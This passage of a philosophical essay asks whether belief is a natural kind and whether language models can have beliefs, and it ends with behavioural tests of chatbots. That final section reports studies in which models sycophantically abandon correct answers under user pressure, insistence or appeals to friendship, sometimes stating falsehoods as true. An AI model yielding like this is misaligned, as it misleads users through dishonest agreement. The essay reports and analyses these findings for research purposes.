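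In the first study, 383 people each read one of eight short stories. In one of them, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. In one version, he doubts the rumour because it doesn't fit what he knows about John, and strong evidence would change his mind. In the other, he doubts it because he wants to be a loyal friend, and evidence would do little to change his mind. In both versions, Adam is convinced that John is innocent. The other stories involved religious faith, a teacher's commitment to seeing promise in her students, and a person's sense of identity.

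The participants chose whether "thinks" or "believes" sounded more natural. They also said whether it was natural to describe the belief as a probability, and whether the character had "decided to believe" the claim or "decided whether to believe" it. In the versions about loyalty, faith and the like, the odds of choosing "believes" were about 2.4 times as high as in the versions about evidence. The odds of choosing "decided to believe" were about 2.7 times as high, and the odds of rejecting the description as a probability were about 1.7 times as high. Participants' ratings of how certain the characters were did not differ significantly between the two versions, so the choice of words did not simply reflect certainty.

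The second study, with 723 people, reversed the procedure. Participants read, for instance, that Alex told a survey company "I believe that there is alien life on earth" and Blaine said "I think that there is alien life on earth". They judged which speaker would change their mind if shown contrary evidence, which had followed the evidence, and which cared more about accuracy. Participants leaned towards Blaine on all three questions, with average ratings of about 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4 on a scale from −3 (definitely Alex) to 3 (definitely Blaine), after the researchers adjusted for how certain each speaker sounded.

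In the third study, 740 people guessed which speaker had later taken a particular action. Some actions would be worthwhile only if the claim were true, such as giving $1,000 anonymously to scientists who study threats from alien life. Others showed commitment, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. For both kinds of action, participants favoured the speaker who had said "believe", probably because that speaker sounded more certain, but the preference was stronger for actions that showed commitment, by a little over half a point.

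These effects are modest, and the later studies encouraged people to find a difference. Participants compared two characters who differed in one word or phrase, and in the second study the researchers told them that one character cared more about evidence. Participants could have chosen the middle of the scale, but the difference in wording was their only clue for telling the characters apart. The results show that English speakers can use "think" and "believe" to mark this distinction, but not how often they do so in conversation, where the words are frequently interchangeable.

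Vesga and colleagues also consider whether people recognise only one kind of belief, which loyalty sometimes distorts. They think this is unlikely to be a full explanation, because in earlier experiments many participants regarded loyalty or moral value as a good reason to believe something rather than a source of error. But they grant that it matters little whether we call the loyal friend's attitude a second kind of belief or something else that resembles belief.

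Wittgenstein remarked that another language might use several verbs where we use "believe", and English seems to do this to some extent. So if "belief" gets its meaning from samples, as "water" does, those samples may be of more than one kind, as they were with jade. This doesn't help to decide between Davidson and Ryle, because the two kinds could both be inner causes or both be patterns of conduct.

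The distinction also affects how we should question people about machines. When users say that a chatbot "thinks" the meeting is on Tuesday, they attribute to it the more ordinary attitude, which responds to evidence. If a questionnaire asks whether chatbots "believe" things, people may take the word to mean conviction or faith and say no for that reason alone.

### Whether people mean it literally of machines

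People readily describe things in mental terms even when they know no mind is involved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which people who watched an animation of moving triangles and other shapes described pursuit, conflict and fear. So a person who says a robot knows something may not think it really does. *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) distinguishes attributing a mental state to a robot from thinking the state is real, and classifies the views people might hold about whether it is real.

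Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave people a chance to say that they were speaking loosely. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee in some versions, a company in others, and in the rest a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". The story also said whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether rain diluted the fertiliser or people fell ill. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with four statements on one screen:

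- Jarvis knew that the groundwater would be polluted.
- Jarvis "knew" that the groundwater would be polluted.
- Jarvis had information that the groundwater would be polluted.
- Jarvis was aware that the groundwater would be polluted.

Stuart and Kneer found that whether Jarvis was a robot or a human employee made no significant difference to which statements people accepted. If people spoke of robots only figuratively, we would expect them to prefer the quotation marks or the talk of information when Jarvis was a robot. On the whole, people credited the robot with as much knowledge as the employee. But when Jarvis knew about the pollution and people fell ill, participants agreed less that the robot had known than that the employee had, perhaps because they were looking for a human to blame.

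This is useful evidence that people do not automatically choose a weaker word when one is available. A serious limitation is that in half of the versions, the story itself said "Jarvis knows this". Participants who agreed that Jarvis knew may only have been reporting what they had read, as readers of a fairy tale would agree that the wolf knew where the grandmother lived. The four statements were also compatible, so nobody had to choose between them. The experiment asked about knowledge, not belief, and was run before conversational chatbots were widely used. Participants may also have imagined a machine far more humanlike than a scheduling assistant.

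How a company or newspaper presents a system can change people's answers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes a survey that showed people different kinds of messages about language models, then asked them about each of 40 capacities the models might have, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Describing the models as companions affected which capacities people attributed to them. This doesn't show that the words changed meaning, since people may have changed their minds about the models instead. But a single percentage is hard to interpret unless we know what participants had just read.

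### Surveys about consciousness

The most prominent surveys of attitudes to chatbots have asked about consciousness. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported that most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. People who used ChatGPT more often attributed more experience to it, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites this survey and another from 2025 as finding that most participants said ChatGPT was conscious.

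These results don't show that most people think chatbots have beliefs. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) report that people's attributions to AI fall along two separable dimensions, one for felt experience and another for abilities such as reasoning and planning. Someone could be sure that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday and equally sure that it feels nothing about the meeting. A participant can also attribute "some degree" of consciousness merely by declining to rule it out.

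Peters lists ten attitudes a speaker might have when saying "ChatGPT is conscious". A company may say something like this to attract customers. Replika's makers, for example, market their chatbot as an "empathetic friend", while a help page says that it is not sentient. A survey participant may give the answer that seems expected, and a member of an online community may be showing loyalty to it. Others may be playing a game of make-believe, or treating the system as conscious as a precaution. Some do believe it, and a few may be deluded. The surveys have relied on self-reports, which don't distinguish these attitudes well. Peters notes that people's behaviour can conflict with what they say, as when someone who denies that chatbots are conscious feels guilty after insulting one.

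Most of these attitudes could also lie behind "the chatbot believes it", but with belief they are easier to tell apart by what the user does. Someone who sincerely thinks the assistant has the wrong day will correct it, check its other reminders and perhaps warn a colleague. Ryle would judge what the user believes by these actions. They don't show whether the user takes the assistant's belief to be an inner cause, because someone who thinks of it as a pattern of behaviour would do the same things.

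### When a word carries a false assumption

Even if a careful experiment found that most speakers take a belief to be an inner cause, researchers would still have to examine the secretary's brain and the assistant's software to learn whether either contains such a cause.

If they found nothing suitable, we would also have to decide whether the word "belief" still applied to anything. People who called women witches assumed that witches had magical powers. Nobody has such powers, so we conclude that there were no witches. Chemists once assumed that atoms could not be divided, but when physicists divided them, we concluded that atoms have parts, not that there are no atoms. Eliminativists expect us to conclude that there are no beliefs, as we did with witches. Posłajko thinks belief is more like the atom, so that we could give up the assumption about inner causes and still say truly that the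 secretary believes the meeting is on Tuesday. If he is right, the lack of such causes would not by itself rule out a machine's having beliefs.

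## Human psychology: whether belief is a natural kind in people

Anyone who says a chatbot lacks the inner state that makes people believers is assuming people have such a state. Philosophers disagree about whether they do. Schwitzgebel rejects representationalism, though he grants in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant view of belief in academic philosophy. A few philosophers think cognitive scientists should stop talking about beliefs altogether.

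### Thoughts that share parts

Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger. Fodor called this feature of thought systematicity and argued that it needs an explanation. If each thought were a single state without parts, like a warning light on a dashboard, a mind could easily be capable of one of these thoughts and not the other. But if thoughts consist of parts that the mind can rearrange, anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse already has everything needed to think the reverse.

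Reusable parts would also explain how people can think so many new thoughts. A mind with ten names and five verbs could form 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 thoughts about one thing acting on another or on itself, and a sixth verb would add a hundred more. Reusable parts would also explain why people can doubt, hope or fear whatever they can believe. If one secretary hopes that the meeting is on Tuesday and another believes that it is, then on Fodor's account they have the same inner sentence but use it differently.

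Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, add experimental evidence. In one study, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then flashed a 3 too briefly for anyone to notice, and people responded faster to an 8. Flashing an 8 did not make them respond faster to a 3. So people seem to draw this simple inference automatically, by following the structure of the sentence. An association between the two numbers could have the same effect, but only if it ran in one direction.

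This is good evidence that human thinking uses structured representations. It is weaker evidence that each belief is a stored sentence, since maps are systematic too. Anyone who can draw a map with the church north of the pub can draw one with the pub north of the church. The evidence also concerns thought in general rather than belief in particular, since the people in the experiment didn't have to believe that there was an 8 if there was a 3. If hoping, doubting and believing all use the same representations, having such a representation can't be what makes a state a belief.

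Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a stored representation is a belief if it obeys the laws that cognitive scientists discover about how people acquire, store and change their beliefs. This is a version of psychofunctionalism, so it would give belief a hidden essence.

### Three findings and the dispositionalist's answers

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mainly target Schwitzgebel, who restates his dispositional view in a blog post, *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). They list psychological findings that they think stored representations can explain and dispositions can't. Schwitzgebel doesn't seem to have answered them finding by finding, but the replies a dispositionalist could give are fairly clear.

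In a 1956 card-sorting experiment, some people had to pile up the spades and clubs, while others had to pile up the non-diamonds and non-hearts. These are the same cards, but the people with the negative instructions were slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute the difference to how people represent the task. Someone who picks up a spade recognises it as a spade, and under the negative instructions must then work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. Both groups would have the same disposition to put black cards on a pile, so that disposition alone cannot explain the difference.

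The dispositionalist can answer that the two groups had different dispositions, since they would have described the task differently and had different words go through their minds as they sorted. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to think and infer as well as to act. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask where such dispositions come from, and these presumably differ because brains take longer to process negation. But a dispositionalist can accept that explanation without identifying the belief with the brain process behind it. The experiment is a serious problem only for someone who thinks that belief depends only on which cards a person puts on the pile.

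The second finding is about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend time on a pointless task, turning knobs a quarter of a turn at a time. They then paid each person either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it had been fun. The people paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20. The usual explanation is that $1, unlike $20, was not a good enough reason to lie. People who had lied for $1 could still think of themselves as decent only if they had not really lied, so they came to believe that the task had been fun.

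According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it is a psychological law that people who meet evidence against their beliefs feel bad and get rid of the feeling in whatever way is easiest. A dispositionalist can say that people who had been ready to call the task dull became ready to call it fun, but that doesn't explain the change. Dissonance does explain it, but the explanation mentions only beliefs, discomfort and motives, all of which dispositionalists accept. If this explanation is right, it shows that there are surprising generalisations about belief, but not that beliefs are stored sentences.

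Some of the other evidence for dissonance is also less secure. In a common experiment, people rank a dozen items, choose between two that they ranked almost equally, and then rank everything again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that the effect is larger in people whose amnesia keeps them from forming new conscious memories. But nobody's ranking is perfectly accurate. Someone who ranks two items sixth and seventh and then picks one probably liked it slightly better all along, so the second ranking could separate the two even if choosing didn't change the person's preferences.

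In the third finding, known as the sleeper effect, people reject a claim because they distrust its source, but become more inclined to accept it as time passes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask how a disposition could grow stronger when nobody has exercised it. But a rubber band left unstretched in a drawer becomes more liable to snap every year because the rubber deteriorates. Similarly, a disposition to accept a rumour could grow stronger as people forget where it came from.

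The dispositionalist admits that something inside people explains their dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that if representations fully explain those dispositions, we should say that beliefs are representations. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, objects that this relies on "a cartoon sketch of the mind". One of his complaints is that representationalists struggle to specify which representations play the causal role that is supposed to make them beliefs. For example, a secretary who books a taxi for Tuesday's meeting draws on what she knows about the meeting, the client, the traffic and the taxi firm. Psychologists have good evidence that people store such information in a lasting, structured form, but much less evidence that it is divided into units that match the beliefs we attribute to them.

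### People who half believe

It is sometimes hard to say whether a person believes something. In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, someone receives an email saying that a bridge will be out. They drive towards it anyway and remember the email only as they get near. In another, a mother says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana and criticises a friend whose child does. But she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she is likely to tell her therapist that she is worried.

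Schwitzgebel calls these cases of in-between believing. The mother only partly fits the usual pattern for believing that her son doesn't smoke, and Schwitzgebel thinks there is nothing further to discover about whether she really believes it. Representationalists seem to need a definite answer, because they often compare the mind to a box of sentences, and a sentence is either in the box or not.

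Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think people store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict one another, so the picture of a single box is misleading. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a certain railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He could believe all three because he had never put them together. The mother might have stored both that her son smokes and that he doesn't, and different situations might bring out one or the other. The driver had stored the fact about the bridge but failed to retrieve it in time.

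This works well for the driver, who remembered the email without receiving another, so the information must have been there all along. It is less convincing for the mother, because two contradictory sentences would explain what she does, but so would a single suspicion she prefers not to think about. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need evidence of the two stored sentences besides the behaviour the sentences are supposed to explain.

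### How many beliefs does anyone have?

Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Nobody can store infinitely many sentences in their head, so if these are all beliefs, they can't each be stored as a separate sentence. Dennett made the same point with the example that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, which everyone already knows although hardly anyone has ever thought about it.

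Representationalists usually say that people store a few beliefs and infer the rest when they need them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that psychologists could distinguish stored beliefs from inferred ones by timing people's responses, since inference takes longer than retrieval from memory. If people agreed that there are eight planets faster than they agreed that there are fewer than 127, that would suggest that they had stored only the first. Familiar sentences might also be quicker to judge for other reasons, so such an experiment would need careful controls.

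Even a perfect experiment would leave open whether the state it identified was belief. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, someone who has never considered whether there are fewer than 127 planets doesn't yet literally believe that there are. Most of us would say they had believed it all along. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that any scientifically respectable version of their view will "make a hash" of many ordinary attributions of belief, but they would rather follow the science. If science overturned enough of these attributions, though, we might reasonably conclude that psychologists had discovered something other than belief.

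### Jenson's argument from conflicting measurements

At the beginning of the twentieth century, scientists still argued about whether molecules were real. The physicist Jean Perrin helped settle the matter by listing thirteen different ways to work out how many molecules there are in a fixed amount of any substance. The methods used phenomena as different as radioactive decay and the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, and they all gave nearly the same number. This agreement would have been an extraordinary coincidence if molecules did not exist.

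Jenson (2015), in *The Belief Illusion*, turns this reasoning around. If independent ways of detecting something give wildly different results, and nobody can explain the differences away, it probably isn't there. Chemists who looked for phlogiston found that wood lost mass when it burned, as they expected, but that metals gained it. Jenson thinks belief is in the same position, because we detect beliefs by what people say and by what they do, and the two often disagree. He offers several examples:

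- Shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. They explained their choice by its colour or texture, though all four pairs were identical.
- People refused to wear a sweater that had supposedly belonged to Hitler, even after they heard that someone had washed it thoroughly. They acted as if evil were contagious, though Jenson expects that at least some of them would deny believing this.
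- In the implicit association test, people sort faces and words by pressing one of two keys. Most Americans are faster when white faces share a key with good words and black faces with bad words than when the pairing is reversed. Yet most of them say that they like both groups equally.

These examples are weaker than Perrin's. As with the umbrella, what people do depends on more than their beliefs, so their actions can conflict with their words even if belief is a single, real state. Someone may refuse the sweater because it disgusts them. The shoppers' behaviour doesn't even conflict with what they said, since the stockings' position on the right may have led them to believe that those stockings were better. In one large set of results from the association test, the average preference for white people was 0.80 standard deviations on the test and 0.31 when people reported their own attitudes.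 The two measures differ in the size of the preference but agree on its direction, whereas metals and wood changed mass in opposite directions.

The philosopher Tamar Gendler proposes that the test detects "aliefs", which are habitual or innate responses that don't change with evidence, and that people's beliefs are what they report. Jenson replies that the beliefs people report can also fail to change with evidence. In one experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes, and the researchers told some of them that they had got 24 out of 25 right. Even after the researchers admitted making up the scores, these people thought they were better than average at the task. Jenson is right that responding to evidence doesn't separate beliefs neatly from habits, but that is a reason to expect in-between cases, which dispositionalists already do.

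Jenson wants to remove belief from cognitive science but not from everyday talk. If he is right, we can still say that the secretary believes the meeting is on Tuesday, but no scientist will discover what her belief consists in.

### Why few people are eliminativists

Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich went further in the early 1980s. Churchland regarded folk psychology as an ancient theory that had made hardly any progress and explained little about sleep, memory or mental illness, and he expected neuroscientists to replace it. Stich and two colleagues later argued that beliefs might not exist if the brain resembles certain artificial neural networks. Such a network stores everything it has learned in the same set of connections, so it may have no separate part that corresponds to a particular belief and could cause an action by itself.

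According to Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, hardly anyone now defends eliminativism, mainly because neither ordinary people nor scientists of the mind seem able to do without ideas like belief. It is too quick to object, as many philosophers also have, that believing there are no beliefs is absurd. Churchland compared this objection to telling someone who denies that living things contain a vital spirit that he would be dead if he were right. The eliminativist expects a better account of what people are doing when they accept a theory, even if nobody has one yet.

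Stich gave up the argument for another reason. Even if folk psychology is mostly false, this would show that there are no beliefs only if the word "belief" needs a mostly true theory to refer to anything. The word "witch" seems to have needed one, but "atom" did not. Philosophers have competing theories of how words refer, and Stich came to doubt that they had any good way of telling which was correct.

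### Kinds without a shared essence

Biologists count robins as a kind, though probably no single property makes something a robin. Most robins have a red breast, eat insects and sing to defend their territory, but one that never sings is still a robin. Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, as interbreeding and natural selection do for robins. Because of the mechanism, someone who has studied a few robins can predict a good deal about the next one. Muhammad Ali Khalidi's account is looser. It requires only that the properties, when they occur together, regularly cause others, whether or not a mechanism maintains the cluster.

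These accounts make it much easier for belief to count as a natural kind, since believers would not all have to share one inner structure. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko argues that belief still does not qualify. He counts a property as real only if the things that have it are objectively alike, it helps to explain what causes what, and we can explain it in terms of more basic properties. He says psychologists disagree about how to detect beliefs and may be using one word for several mechanisms. Nor has anyone satisfactorily explained how a brain state comes to be about something.

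Posłajko contrasts two words that describe what a thing does, "valve" and "predator". A valve is anything that controls a flow, and valves have little else in common. A predator is an animal that hunts other animals, but predators apparently share many features beyond that. He thinks believers are more like valves. Of two people who believe that the sea is cold, one may stay on the beach and the other may happily plunge in, and they may have little in common except that both will say it is cold. He also compares believers to heads of state. It is true that some people are heads of state, even though a ceremonial president and a near-dictator don't have much in common.

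The cold sea example shows that people who share a particular belief may not be much alike. It is weaker evidence about whether beliefs in general are alike, and the dissonance experiments concern beliefs in general. If the experimental results hold up, "belief" may be more like "predator" than Posłajko allows. He accepts that the question is open to evidence, but thinks realists have to produce that evidence and haven't yet done so.

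### Looking for the mechanism elsewhere

Tadeusz Zawidzki, who replies to Posłajko in the same collection, thinks Posłajko looked for the mechanism in the wrong place. People would hardly talk about beliefs so much if it didn't help them predict anything. A detective who tricks a suspect into giving himself away has to keep track of what the suspect does and doesn't know. Natural selection could make such predictions possible, since it tends to produce creatures that behave sensibly, as Dennett argued. For a chess computer, Zawidzki says, the programmers make them possible.

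The mechanism could also be social. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is committed to saying that Columbus is south of Cleveland, and other people will object if they deny it. Years of correction make people more consistent, and so easier to predict. Posłajko answers that we forgive believers too many exceptions for this correction to have much effect. We know that people are weak-willed and have strange desires, so believing that the sea is cold doesn't commit anyone to staying out of it.

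Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, compares beliefs to poisons. Poisons share no chemical ingredient, and a chemist might think the list of them arbitrary, but they are alike in what they do to living things, and nobody should doubt that they are real. Similarly, beliefs are alike in the part they play for the people who attribute them. In Curry's example, Alicja wants to bet on whether her friends Jan and Lena will each back the same football team. She will do much better if she is right that they both believe Poland will qualify for the World Cup. So her success depends on something about Jan and Lena as well as on her habit of attributing beliefs.

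Posłajko accepts that attributions like Alicja's can be true, but says that a category can apply truly to people without supporting any interesting generalisations, as "head of state" does. Alicja's winnings show a pattern in how her friends behave. Both philosophers accept this, so much of their disagreement is about how far such patterns must extend before we call them a natural kind.

### Whether rules of reasoning need real beliefs

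Piotr Kozak defends a more traditional realism in the same collection. Suppose a student learns that if one thing implies another, and the second is false, then the first is false too. She can then work out that a meeting isn't on Tuesday, because someone would have booked the room if it were, and nobody has. Kozak argues that a rule like this can change how the student reasons only if she believes it and her belief helps cause what she does next. Since our best theories of reasoning assume that such rules do influence people, he concludes that we should accept beliefs as real causes, just as some philosophers accept that numbers are real because physicists can't do without them.

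Posłajko replies that we can judge people's reasoning by a rule even if the rule never causes them to reason differently. On his account, other people criticise our mistakes, and unconscious processes gradually improve our habits. He admits that denying that anyone can deliberately adopt a rule of reasoning may be a serious drawback. It does seem serious, since a student can read about a fallacy in the afternoon and avoid it in an essay that evening. But Kozak leaves open whether the belief that makes the difference is an inner sentence or a pattern of dispositions, so beliefs may have no hidden essence even if Kozak is right that they are causes.

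### Hensel's dilemma

Hensel, in *Troubles With the Natural-Kind Approach*, doubts that asking about natural kinds can settle whether beliefs are real. If "belief" refers to a hidden kind in the way that Kripke and Putnam described, then people could be wrong about almost every feature of it. Realists can therefore respond to any discovery by giving up the feature it contradicts. When critics argued that the brain might contain no separate sentence-like states, some realists said that beliefs didn't have to be separate or sentence-like. Jenson's argument assumes that a person's beliefs are largely consistent, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that they have to be. Each reply may be reasonable by itself, but realism tells us very little if no evidence could count against it.

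Looser accounts like Boyd's and Khalidi's are easier to test, but passing the test doesn't establish much about a category. Doctors sorted people into temperaments such as the choleric for well over a thousand years, and the theory behind these categories made many useful predictions by the standards of the time. Hensel concludes that a category can support many generalisations and still reflect our interests more than the structure of the world. Philosophers can't simply return to the stricter accounts either, because few scientific categories would meet them. Biologists use more than twenty definitions of a species, and even "water" has imprecise boundaries.

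Hensel recommends that philosophers stop asking about belief in isolation and ask whether particular psychological laws about it are true. Hensel points out that some philosophers who seem to disagree could then all be right. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are realists about belief, but the laws they accept conflict with folk psychology. Churchland rejected folk psychology while always holding that the brain represents the world.

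Posłajko answers that the debate has a point as long as we remember that we wanted to know whether any state both has a content, such as that the meeting is on Tuesday, and causes behaviour. This is a good answer to the worry that realists can never lose, because it specifies what they would have to give up. But it doesn't show that a category that passes the looser tests is more than a convenient way of sorting things.

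### What a machine could lack

If human beliefs share no inner nature, the scheduling assistant can't be denied beliefs for lacking one, since the human secretary's beliefs don't depend on one either. The assistant could still lack beliefs because of what it does or is ready to do. Dennett, who had long been willing to credit machines with beliefs, called language models "counterfeit people" in 2023.

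If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, human belief has an inner nature, and the assistant might share it. It might store the date of the meeting in a form that it can combine with other facts, and update the date when someone moves the meeting, but feel no discomfort at having been wrong. A psychofunctionalist would then have to decide which laws of human belief are essential. A person who gave up mistaken opinions without distress would still have had those opinions, so it would be odd to count dissonance as essential.

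If the assistant were only a patchwork of unrelated routines, it would have no beliefs in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. If instead it had a state that played much the same role as human belief but worked very differently, the case would be more like jade than water. Whether both states count as belief would then depend on whether psychologists find laws that cover both.

On Zawidzki's social account, how people treat the assistant would matter more. When users tell it that the meeting can't be on both Tuesday and Friday, they are already holding it to what it has said, as they would a colleague. The assistant would also have to become more consistent as a result and stay that way after the conversation ends.

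## Behavioural tests of language models

Anyone who thinks belief is a pattern of dispositions can test a chatbot for beliefs now, whatever psychologists discover about human beliefs. They can ask it questions, set it tasks, argue with it and see whether its responses fit together. Schwitzgebel has set out what to look for, using his term "belief*" for belief that doesn't require conscious experience.

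### Five conditions for belief*

On his account, a language model has the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table if it meets these conditions:

1. It consistently says so when someone asks.
2. It often says so, or says something that fits, when the fact matters to something else it is writing.
3. It rarely denies the fact, denies what plainly follows from it, or claims not to know.
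4. When the fact and other things it believes* have an obvious consequence that matters to what it is writing, it commonly states that consequence or becomes readier to state it.
5. All of this stays fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence against the fact.

Schwitzgebel puts no numbers on "consistently" or "rarely". He thinks the vagueness is an advantage, since we describe people's characters in equally vague terms and those descriptions work well.

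In March 2025 he judged that language models did not generally meet these conditions. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese, it first answered iron. It then calculated that the element must have atomic number 27, identified that as iron, listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes ranked waffles above eggs, sometimes did the reverse, and sometimes declined to choose. But both kinds of failure concerned particular subjects. He found the models very stable on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and thought this was probably enough for belief*.

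### A worked example

Suppose a tester tells a scheduling assistant that the meeting is on Tuesday, then runs 100 trials for each condition. The counts are invented.

| Condition | What the tester does | Result out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Says it when asked | Asks for the day in 100 different wordings | 98 answers of "Tuesday" |
| Uses it when relevant | Sets tasks that depend on the day, such as booking a taxi | 91 fit Tuesday |
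| Rarely denies it | Chats about the week's plans | 2 denials or claims not to know |
| Draws obvious consequences | Asks whether various colleagues, whose working days it knows, will be in the office for the meeting | 55 correct |
| Holds it steady | Insists five times, without giving a reason, that the meeting is on Wednesday | 38 still say "Tuesday" |

The assistant passes the first three tests. It fails the fourth because its 55 correct answers could easily be luck, since guessing at a yes-or-no question would give about 50. It also fails the fifth because it usually gives in.

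A dispositionalist should conclude that this is an in-between case, like the mother who half believes that her son doesn't smoke. There is no further fact about whether the assistant really believes* that the meeting is on Tuesday. The five success rates average 76 per cent, but that figure is misleading because the assistant does much better at some things and much worse at others. Schwitzgebel recommends asking whether an attribution is good enough for the purpose at hand. Someone who only wants a taxi on the right day can say that the assistant thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, but someone who is relying on it to notice that Priya will be away should not say this.

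The tester would learn more by repeating each wording. One assistant might answer "Tuesday" about eight times in ten however the question is worded. Another might always answer "Tuesday" to eighty of the wordings and always "Friday" to the other twenty. Both would score about the same, but the first assistant's answers vary even when the wording stays the same, while the second has firm dispositions that depend on the wording.

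The fifth test also needs a control, because a user who insists that the meeting is on Wednesday may well know something the assistant doesn't. The tester could forward an email from the organiser that moves the meeting to Wednesday. If the assistant changed its answer 97 times out of 100 after the email and 62 times after insistence alone, it would be too easily swayed but would still respond more to good evidence. An assistant that answered "Tuesday" every time in both tests would also fail to believe as people do, but because it was too stubborn.

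### Consistency in newer models

The experiments by Smolin and Wilder, in which a single inferred degree of belief predicted a model's other answers, also tested whether models act consistently when someone describes the same decision in different ways. Suppose a model thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain player is the werewolf, and can take a bet that wins four points if the player is and loses one if not. On average the bet gains

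0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points,

so the model should take it. The bet breaks even at a probability of 20 per cent. Telling the model to act whenever the probability is above 20 per cent should therefore lead to the same decisions, and so should telling it that missing a werewolf is four times as bad as a false accusation.

Weaker models responded differently to these descriptions, and often needed a higher probability before they would act when the decision was presented as a bet. In the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, these differences largely disappeared. For the best models, the answer to a single question asking for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. These models' answers therefore fit their decisions when the matter is relevant, which is most of what the first, second and fourth conditions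 require. The incoherence that Schwitzgebel found in Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a good guide to them. But each decision was made in a single exchange, and nobody argued with the model afterwards.

### Holding steady under pressure

A model can be confident of something and still give it up easily, so *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the strength of a belief from its stability within a wider system of beliefs. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed between 4 and 11 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", though the question gave them no information, and 15 to 34 per cent when users asserted something false.

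*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) challenged chatbots for much longer. Another language model played a user who was sure of something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them. It met each of the chatbot's answers with a new one-sentence challenge, usually a fallacy, until the chatbot gave in or had answered 25 times. A chatbot "collapsed" only if it stated the falsehood as a general truth in its own voice. The test used 100 questions with false assumptions and 100 that took a stereotype for granted.

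| Model | Collapsed on false facts within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Collapsed on stereotypes within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8 per cent of cases in which a model never gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations, including its own, although a human who checked 100 of the verdicts agreed with 88. Even allowing for these limitations, the models fail the fifth condition for many facts. The method also affects the figures. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50 per cent of the false facts within five turns when the user was adaptive, but on only 20 per cent when the user followed a fixed script.

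In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested language models on claims that people hardly ever give up, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. Wittgenstein thought that certainties like "I have hands" don't rest on evidence, because people rely on them to decide what counts as evidence. The researchers challenged the models 20 times in a row, including with appeals to friendship and arguments that a language model can't really know anything. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

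All the older models eventually gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often rejected the appeals to friendship that had worked before. They gave way later, after conceding that their confidence only reflected patterns in their training data. The researchers counted a model as giving way if it accepted the falsehood or suspended judgement in any of five conversations. Their results therefore show that every model could be talked out of such a claim, but not how often this happens.

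Sokol and colleagues expect a person to hold on to a central belief even when unable to answer an argument against it, but they didn't test any people. A student in a philosophy seminar may also admit that she can't prove she has hands, and then use them to pick up her bag. By Ryle's standard, what she does counts for more than what she said. If a chatbot has agreed that the Earth is flat, a better test would be to ask it later in the same conversation to plan a flight from Sydney to Santiago. The older model GPT-4o did extend the flat-Earth idea, explaining that ships recede into the distance without dipping below the horizon, but it would write the same thing if it were playing along.

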